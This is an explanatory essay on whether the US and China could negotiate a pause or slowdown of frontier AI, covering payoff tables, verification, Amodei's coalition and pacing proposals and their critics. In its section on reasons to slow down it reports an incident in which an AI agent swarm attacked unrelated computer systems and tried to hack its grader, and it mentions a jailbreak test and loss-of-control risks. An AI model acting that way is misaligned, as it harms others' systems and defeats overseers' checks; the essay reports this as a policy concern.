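# Negotiating a freeze on frontier AI from a position of strength: the proposals of Amodei and others, and the arms-control record

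## What a negotiated freeze is, and what a position of strength means

A negotiated freeze on frontier AI is an agreement between states to stop, for a time, training general-purpose AI models more capable than today's best. No such agreement exists. Any serious version would need both the United States and China, which have the two largest AI industries. Supporters fear that developers will lose control of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They also fear that someone will use a less capable model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Opponents object that a freeze would delay cures and economic growth, and many expect the other country to cheat.

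Some people think the United States and its allies should negotiate only after securing a lead, which they could use to get terms that a rival would refuse from an equal. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best known of those who want democracies to lead before they bargain. The question of terms became more practical in July 2026, when, as the think tank IFP recounts, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research.

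### Why chips are the thing to count

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and thousands of specialised chips. The developer runs the chips together in a data centre to adjust the model's internal numbers so that it performs better. The processing power this uses is called compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

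Three of the four ingredients are hard for a government to withhold. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people take what they know with them when they change jobs. Chips are easier to control, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. A large cluster draws so much electricity that it is hard to hide. A seller can refuse to hand over a physical object. Inspectors can measure and report computing power. And a handful of firms dominate key steps in the supply chain, including chip design and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits.

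A limit on chips may stop working after a few years, even if the chips can be counted. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to compute, so any chips that escape an agreement become more potent as methods improve. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.)

### Freezing, slowing and halting

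In a freeze, or pause, developers stop training more capable models for an agreed time, but people keep using existing models. In a slowdown, training continues at a lower rate. Amodei wants what he calls "pacing", which he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable.

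IFP finds the term "pacing" vague and proposes an if-then version. Government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Models might still improve much faster than they do now. Two governments could therefore both endorse pacing but mean quite different policies by it, neither of them a freeze.

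A halt has no end date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Carlsmith calls stopping further progress "red-lighting" and approving the next step once it is safe enough "green-lighting". A halt can begin with red-lighting alone, but a freeze that is meant to end also needs a body that both sides trust to green-light further work. Carlsmith expects that to be difficult unless the participants share algorithms they would rather keep secret.

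Any of these can be unilateral or mutual. A developer or country that is ahead can slow down alone and spend the time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but it gains only as much time as it was ahead. *America First*, an online essay, asks whether the United States could do this as a country, assuming nobody else can produce a frontier model. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends an option between unilateral and mutual, in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow.

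Pre-emptive regulation and federal preemption are largely unrelated despite their similar names, and a bill in Congress could contain either without the other. Pre-emptive regulation binds companies before a harm has occurred, and a freeze is an extreme case of it. The argument for acting early is mostly that AI moves faster than political institutions do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares those institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Federal preemption is the American constitutional doctrine that lets Congress bar the states from making their own rules.

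### Two tables

People who doubt that two rivals would keep such an agreement usually think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, provides a small model that shows what keeping the agreement depends on. The numbers here are only illustrative.

Each country either slows or races. If both slow, nothing changes and each scores 0. If one races alone, it builds ASI first. If both race, each has an even chance of being first. If the country that builds ASI first keeps control of it, that country scores 20 and the other scores −20. If it loses control, both score −180. Suppose first that the chance of losing control is 5%. A country that races alone then has an expected score of 95% of 20 minus 5% of 180, which is 10. Washington's score comes first in each cell.

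| Chance of catastrophe 5% | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 0, 0 | −28, 10 |
| US races | 10, −28 | −9, −9 |

Here each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 10 instead of 0 if the rival slows, and −9 instead of −28 if the rival races. So both race and end at −9, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The next case raises the chance of catastrophe to 20% and keeps everything else the same.

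| Chance of catastrophe 20% | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 0, 0 | −52, −20 |
| US races | −20, −52 | −36, −36 |

Against a rival that slows, racing now costs 20. Against a rival that races, it is still the better choice, at −36 instead of −52. The game has two stable outcomes, both slowing and both racing, and each side prefers the first if it can count on the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma and give mutual restraint 10 points, mutual racing 1, a lone racer 2 and the state it leaves behind 0. (Their printed table gives this result only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player. Read the usual way round, it would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.)

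Much of the dispute over a freeze is about which of the two tables is correct. In the LessWrong model, the second table applies, and restraint becomes stable, once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the disaster. That threshold is 50% if the disaster is about as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that the second table is correct and that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

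That formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, a point the LessWrong essay emphasizes. But the size of that loss does affect how much trust each side needs. In the second table, slowing is the better bet for Washington only if it thinks the chance that Beijing will slow is above 44%. If losing scored −60 instead of −20, the threshold would be about 62%. So a government terrified of losing the race can fully accept the warnings about catastrophe and still want a great deal of proof that its rival will slow before it stops its own work.

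The two governments may also disagree about which table is correct. If Washington believes the second and Beijing the first, Beijing races whatever Washington does, and Washington, expecting this, races too. Carlsmith raises this as the main way reality could be worse than a stag hunt, because a player who thinks the danger is imaginary will not want the deal. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control of AI in a speech, which is some evidence that Beijing does not dismiss the risk, but it does not show how likely Beijing thinks it is.

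Both tables treat the countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and gives racing a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on the size of the gap, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control, it finds that both states race, both pause, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In a fourth case, which the paper calls Subversion, the leader is likely to win and fears disaster, so it can pause "from a position of strength", but the laggard sees its one chance to overtake and races. The incentive to race is strongest when the two are level. In this model, a lead makes it easier for the leader to stop but does not by itself stop anyone else.

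### What makes cheating pay

Verification is how each party checks that the others comply, and it works by changing what the parties believe about each other. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of ASI if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers Chinese success and a loss of control equally bad, so it builds. If inspections lowered the 20% estimate to below 10%, then by the same reasoning it should stop. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint depends on each side's confidence that the other is also constrained, which does not require the two to like or trust each other.

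Inspection is never perfect, so a government that thinks about cheating has a calculation to make. Let p be the probability of detection, G the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss if caught. Cheating pays when

(1 − p)G > pL.

If G is 10, which is what a lone racer gains in the first table, and L is 20, cheating is worthwhile when p is 0.2, because the left side is 8 and the right side is 4. It is not worthwhile when p is 0.5, because the left side is then 5 and the right side is 10. The break-even value of p is G/(G + L), which is one in three here. In the second table, racing alone leaves a government worse off, so G is negative and no penalty is necessary. The LessWrong essay concludes that a treaty in a stag hunt strictly needs only assurance, not enforcement, which is right as long as both governments continue to believe that the second table describes their situation.

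Enforcement is what the parties do to a party they catch cheating, and it determines L. Stronger penalties can make up for weaker inspection, within limits. If the only consequence of cheating is that the other side starts racing again, the cheater loses 9 in the first table (L = 9), and inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations to deter cheating. If sanctions or a cut-off of chips raise L to 20, catching one in three is enough.

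One limit is breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before the others can respond. A state that succeeds may be beyond punishment, so its L is close to zero, and G may be enormous. The chance of detection should therefore include only violations caught while there is still time to act on them.

The other is that inspection can expose the secrets of a state that is complying. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also see what the military does there. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think it is the main reason arms control is rare. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance AI chip at manufacture, tracking who holds it afterwards, and inspecting facilities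 without warning. Each measure raises p, but surprise inspections in particular give outsiders the kind of access that militaries dislike.

### Two ways to be strong

A side has a position of strength when its lead in technology or resources is so large that failing to reach a deal would hurt its rival more. It can use that lead to make threats or offers.

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) take the first course in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They expect China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and they want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. The other course is to make a deal more attractive by offering, for instance, access to chips, a share of the benefits or a promise of safety. Patell and Guest (2026) examine promises of safety in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A rival that expects American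 AI to threaten its survival may take extreme preventive action, so the United States could gain security by showing that it would not use powerful AI that way.

In the first table, if Washington can impose a penalty of 15 on Beijing for racing, Beijing's payoff from racing alone falls from 10 to −5, and it would rather slow, provided Washington does too. A reward of 15 for slowing has the same effect. But neither changes Washington's incentives, since it still gains 10 by racing while Beijing slows. Beijing can see this, so the strength that brings it to negotiate can also make it doubt the terms. It has no reason to slow until something holds Washington, the stronger side, to its word as well.

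Proposals for a deal, and the arms treaties that people compare them with, differ on five questions:

1. What does the agreement limit: chips, training runs, research or finished models?
2. What leverage does the stronger side have, and what would using it cost?
3. What does the weaker side get in return for agreeing?
4. How does each side check the other, and would it find a violation in time?
5. What happens after a breach, and who decides that there has been one?

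## Amodei's argument that democracies must lead before they bargain

Amodei built his case over about twenty months. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), a mostly hopeful essay, has a few paragraphs on an "entente" of democracies that gets ahead in AI and then sets the terms. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) turns to the dangers and explains why he thinks nobody can stop the technology. His company, Anthropic, then published *2028* (May 2026), which describes how large a lead the company wants. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) turns the entente into a coalition with conditions for membership.

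All four depend on what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers used to train it could then run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic said this could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030.

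Put together, the argument has seven premises:

1. Someone will probably build powerful AI within a few years.
2. A country that has it could dominate a country that lacks it, or even one that is three years behind.
3. AI that helps to build better AI may let the leader pull further ahead.
4. An autocracy with powerful AI could make its rule permanent, at home and perhaps everywhere.
5. Democracies cannot escape this by stopping, because autocracies would carry on and nobody could make them stop.
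6. Democracies can stay ahead for a few years by denying China chips and the machines that make them.
7. A lead would let democracies build AI more carefully and offer their rivals a deal better than competing.

So democracies should take the lead first and bargain afterwards. Amodei argues at length for the premises about timing and repression. He presents military dominance as a possibility too dangerous to ignore. He mostly assumes that a rival would take the deal, and without that a lead might still protect democracies but would not produce an agreement. (Whether chip controls work is a large enough question to need separate treatment.)

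### The fear of permanent repression

Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei thinks AI could remove that limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen. A model could read a country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. An AI companion that someone had used for years could persuade them to be loyal to the government. Amodei argues that a balance of power between countries would not solve this, because each autocracy could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications.

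The mechanism is plausible, but it is harder to show that the result would be permanent. In 2024 Amodei thought AI might help bring down autocracies, provided democracies had the best models and could get uncensored information to people living under autocratic rule. That is consistent with his later fear, since both outcomes depend on who leads, but it means AI could either strengthen autocracies or weaken them.

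Repression at home also differs from conquest abroad, and Amodei argues mostly from what Beijing could do with a large lead, much less from what it would want to do. He doesn't think a democratic lead is safe either. He ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might use AI to seize power, and compares a democracy armed with AI to an immune system, which can attack the body it protects.

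### Two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's best. It wants that lead to be 12 to 24 months by 2028. It says Chinese labs have stayed close by smuggling American chips or using them in foreign data centres, and by training their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation.

In the first scenario, Washington closes both routes. When an American company releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI firms find few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second scenario, Washington leaves the routes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, while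 Huawei and Alibaba spread cheap data centres through poorer countries.

Anthropic also thinks a close race would be bad for safety because companies would release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that in a US government test a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, but they do not show that a close rival makes American labs careless. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives some support to that claim, since it finds that the incentive to race is strongest between equals.

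A bigger difficulty is that democracies need the same lead both to give them time for caution and to keep them safely ahead. In January Amodei called it a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully, while still comfortably beating the autocracies. But each month used this way shortens the lead. If democracies are 18 months ahead and need at least 12 to feel safe, they can use six. If they need three years, the gap that Amodei compares to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen, they have no time to spare, and Anthropic's target would not give them that lead anyway. Faster progress might make an 18-month gap as decisive as a three-year gap is now, but democracies would then give up more of their advantage with each month of caution.

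### The coalition plan of June 2026

The June plan starts with the supply chain. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and work together to deny them to adversaries. Amodei wants the United States to tighten its export controls and its allies to adopt similar ones. Members would also make their AI safety rules compatible, and their police and intelligence services would cooperate against misuse, such as terrorists trying to build a biological weapon.

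The coalition would also benefit its members. They might harmonise their approval of medicines so that drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner. They would help bring AI's benefits to developing countries, and would coordinate their response if AI caused mass unemployment. They would defend one another and make sure that the coalition had enough AI-run cyberdefence, drones, manufacturing and secure computing power. In return, every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

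The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If some countries do not, he thinks the coalition will still leave democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete the regimes outside it.

The coalition uses largely the same goods to attract countries and to put pressure on them. Members get chips, medicines and protection, while countries outside go without. Each new member makes staying out a greater disadvantage, even without a new threat. In 2024 Amodei described this as a stick and a carrot, and compared it to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. He expected that even the worst adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and took the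 benefits.

For a middle-sized country with no frontier AI company, this could be a good deal. It looks much worse to the Chinese Communist Party, which would have to give up the kind of surveillance it uses in Xinjiang. Amodei says that members would keep full authority over their own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with that condition. The 2024 version was even more threatening, because he hoped that democracies would use their superior AI to get information past the censors. He imagined everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the *Journal of Political Risk*, describes a sequence in which AI's benefits persuade autocracies to stop competing, and the same technology then defeats their censorship. A ruling party that understands this has a strong reason to keep competing.

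The plan also lacks detail as an arms-control proposal, since Amodei does not say which chips or training runs China would have to limit, how anyone would check, or what would follow a breach. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) describes the plan as an alliance of like-minded democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies, and notes that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing that same month. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that the plan would deny chips, so it has a commercial interest in the policy as well as a safety argument for it.

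### From a better model to a stronger army

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in AI becomes military domination. One country might be ahead in cyberattack and the other in robotics, and the company with the best model in September may lose its lead in October. He argues that what matters is a specific gap, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the other side cannot detect, counter or recover from. Drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, similarly suggests that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

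Amodei's answer is that the AI geniuses would work on the factories too. In June he imagined a country of 100 million of them, with 10 million each assigned to drone manufacture, military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. He argues that only comparably powerful AI could defend against such a force. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it.

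That seems too fast for anything that needs a new factory. In 2024 Amodei stressed that intelligence has diminishing returns, and that other factors would eventually limit what even a rapidly improving AI could do. On that view, a country with a large lead in AI could still be held back by how fast it can produce steel. Anthropic's second scenario also suggests that better models aren't enough, since China gains ground there with slightly worse models by adopting them faster. The military premise is therefore much more convincing for a gap of several years, or for cyberattacks, than for a few months' lead in models generally.

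Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, because a country facing defeat by drones could threaten to use them. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might even use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without any clear moment at which a nuclear response made sense. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so.

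Even a small chance of losing the nuclear deterrent is a good reason not to fall behind, but it is a weaker reason to expect that a lead will win concessions. Beijing would have to believe that the lead gave Washington the upper hand despite China's own nuclear weapons.

### Whether China would accept second place

If Beijing did believe this, it might not negotiate. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics on how China might react if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. The report warned that China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable.

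The second premise therefore weakens the seventh. The more decisive a lead would be, the more reason a rival has to act before the leader completes it. An overwhelming American advantage might deter aggression once it existed, as Anthropic expects, but the dangerous period is before then.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, objects in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the entente strategy virtually guarantees that China will race as well, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. Amodei replies that China is already racing, and that the economic and military value of AI is enough to explain why. He also thinks China will develop its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the export controls, and that Chinese labs lack computing power rather than talent.

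This answers part of Tegmark's objection. If China is already trying as hard as it can, an American lead will not make it try much harder. But the lead could still make China more willing to steal models or sabotage data centres, and the argument does not show that China would ever accept a deal. Salib and Simon Goldstein expect Beijing to refuse permanent second place. In Roussel and colleagues' Subversion case, the weaker side also races.

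Beijing would also have to believe that it could not catch up by waiting. But Amodei doubts that chip controls can hold China back for more than a few years, because he expects it to build its own chips eventually. A government that expects to catch up in five years has little reason to accept inferiority in year three. The bargain therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that AI will improve AI so fast that no one can catch the leader. If that happens, though, the leader may no longer need a bargain, and China would still have to trust it to keep its promises.

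Amodei took the name "entente" from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND, which has since published a different approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster during the race, rather than trying to win it or restrict its pace. This would include making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not require China to accept second place, but it also would not slow anyone's AI development.

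### Dangers that cross borders

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) argues that China and other outsiders need to be involved from the start, because neither a pathogen designed with AI nor an AI system that had escaped human control would stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access to wherever the danger is, which may not be in places the coalition trusts, and countries are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Ryan would begin with a United Nations process on verification and eventually give a body broader than any one alliance the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

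Ryan acknowledges that negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He takes this as a reason to start designing verification early. It also suggests that including everyone does not by itself produce inspections, and Amodei could fairly ask why a wider body would do better with AI.

Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and says they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. This claim is central to the strategy, but Anthropic gives little evidence for it. A large lead might make Beijing more willing to listen, or it might make safety talks look like a way to keep China behind.

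A lead would help with these dangers mainly by delaying them. Anthropic complains that Chinese labs often release their models as open weights, so anyone can download a model and strip out its safeguards. If China is 18 months behind, a dangerous capability may become freely available 18 months after American companies first build it. Governments could use that time to fix software or stockpile protective equipment, but the model would still come out, and the coalition would have no say in its release.

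### Losing control while ahead

Tegmark's main objection is that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He therefore calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either one finishes. Bauschard finds a related inconsistency in Amodei's argument, which warns that AI may escape human control but, when discussing China, treats it as an obedient tool of whichever state owns it.

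Tegmark would have countries develop "tool AI" as fast as they can, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as medical research or self-driving cars. Each country would adopt safety standards in its own interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not build AGI until they could give quantitative guarantees that it was safe. Once the United States and China had each restrained their own companies, they would have reason to harmonise their rules and press everyone else to follow. The plan depends on Beijing fearing loss of control enough to hold back its own labs, which is the same uncertainty that distinguishes the two payoff tables.

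Amodei considers loss of control a real risk but rejects the claim that first principles show it to be inevitable, or even probable. He also admits that taking time over safety is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the crux was whether loss of control is a greater danger than more or less permanent authoritarianism. For example, if hurrying to take the lead cut the chance of a permanent authoritarian victory from 30% to 10% but raised the chance of losing control from 10% to 20%, it would be worthwhile as long as the authoritarian victory was more than half as bad as losing control.

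Amodei would probably not accept those numbers, because he and Tegmark compare the entente with different alternatives. Tegmark's alternative is a world in which neither country builds AGI until it is safe, and a race to lead looks reckless by comparison. Amodei has in mind a neck-and-neck race, and a comfortable lead could be less dangerous than that in both respects. Tegmark's comparison is the better one if a mutual stop is possible; otherwise Amodei's is.

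The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise, which Amodei defended only briefly in January. He argued that powerful AI is enormously valuable and simple to build given enough data and computing power, and that there is no meaningful way to enforce a stop, so he could not see how anyone would persuade the autocracies to agree to one. He returned to the possibility of a global pause in his essays that autumn. Although a stop can't be meaningfully enforced now, governments might be able to change that. Amodei's own plan would also need them to develop a means of enforcement, because a rival that had promised to give up competing could cheat.

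## Amodei's pacing plan and his condition for a global pause

Amodei thinks pausing AI in 2023 would have been pointless. By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and in December he backed a global pause, provided China joined and everyone could verify that the others had stopped. His essays of September and November set out a more modest plan, which democracies could mostly carry out by themselves.

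### From transparency to testing

In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. Amodei objects that nobody could have said how to use the extra time, because models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any serious degree. He compares studying their alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend) at that stage to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

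Amodei was also wary of binding rules. He feared that laws written before anyone knew what the dangers looked like would create pointless work and miss the real risks. He had seen something similar with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were left out. So he first wanted companies to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use that evidence to write better rules. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026.

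By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could endanger banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, and he expected biological risks to follow. He now wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. If a model was trained with more than a set amount of compute, a qualified third party would test it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei added that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, which would call for stricter rules, but he did not want to write them yet.

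Another part of his company, the Anthropic Institute, had already gone further on 4 June, when it published *When AI builds itself*, about AI models that build their own successors. Gordon Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the institute's view that slowing AI down would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others. The institute warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that the world took decades to build the inspection systems for earlier arms treaties. Goldstein points out that this discussion never mentions China, the country whose agreement would be hardest to get.

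Amodei linked to the July petition by AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, when he used that phrase in September. Some people suspected the signatories of wanting to hype their products or shut out competitors. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replies that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. This is decent evidence about the people he knows, but their employers could still benefit from the petition.

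### Two reasons to slow down

Amodei says two things changed his mind. One is that AI began to advance much faster from about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next models. This is an early stage of recursive self-improvement. According to Goldstein's summary, Anthropic's June report found that a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. More code does not necessarily mean better models, but the report also found that the tasks a model could reliably complete by itself were doubling in length about every four months.

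His other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own, since milder ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

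Testing models before release, which he proposed in June, doesn't deal with either problem very well. A model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company has used it, and a swarm can attack other people's computers from inside the company. Rules that address these dangers have to cover what companies do with their models internally.

Amodei was also writing during a public row. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Amodei's essay came out on 12 September.

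### Three steps

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. They would check that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He calls this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic immediately committed to taking in such evaluators, without waiting for its competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this access. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions.

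The next step is coordination among democracies, whose frontier companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could progress unchecked. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones where possible, provided each side could verify compliance. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports that Amodei accepts that global pacing will need China's cooperation. But according to Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), he said in a CBS interview soon afterwards that he thought the only treaty the United States and China could probably sign was one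 against using AI to make biological weapons.

The steps need not happen in order, and the first two got a quick response. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and says that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, dissented. The White House pushed back at first, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026).

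On 29 September, though, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Amodei says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Nvidia, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside auditors might help verify a slowdown, but these commitments do not themselves slow AI development.

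### Why slowing alone uses up a lead

In September Amodei wrote that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. He argued, in a passage Shultz quotes, that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the alignment risks that the Americans were trying to avoid. If those projects avoided an alignment failure, in his view, China could dominate democracies militarily.

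Some arithmetic shows how tight the limit is. Let L be the American lead in months, and let r and c be the American and Chinese rates of progress as a share of full speed. When c is greater than r, China catches up after L/(c − r) months. By then, compared with going at full speed, the United States has gained

L × (1 − r)/(c − r)

months for safety work. Take a lead of six months, which is roughly what Anthropic's estimate of "at least several" suggests. If the United States goes at half speed and China at full speed, China catches up in 12 months. The United States has made six months' progress in that time, so it has gained six months. If it had stopped completely, China would have caught up in six months, and the gain would again be six. Against a rival going at full speed, the leader gains exactly as much time as it was ahead, however gently it slows.

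If something also slowed China to three quarters of full speed, it would need 24 months to catch up with a United States going at half speed, and the gain would double to 12 months. If both went at half speed, the United States would keep its lead indefinitely.

This is why a plan for slowing down contains so many measures against China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei repeated his call for chip controls and asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. He also wanted tighter security at AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation. According to Global Times, he believed that these measures, done well, would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. China's commerce ministry took them as evidence that the United States wants technological hegemony,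 which is a bad sign for his third step.

The arithmetic may make slowing alone look worse than it is, because it leaves out any effect of America's pace on China's. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have kept up partly by distilling American models. If so, slower progress in American models would slow Chinese labs somewhat too. Shultz also objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. If Chinese developers are worried, some may slow down for their own reasons.

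### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, in Part 2 of the essay, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test and audit frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
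4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The government paces the frontier, for instance by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

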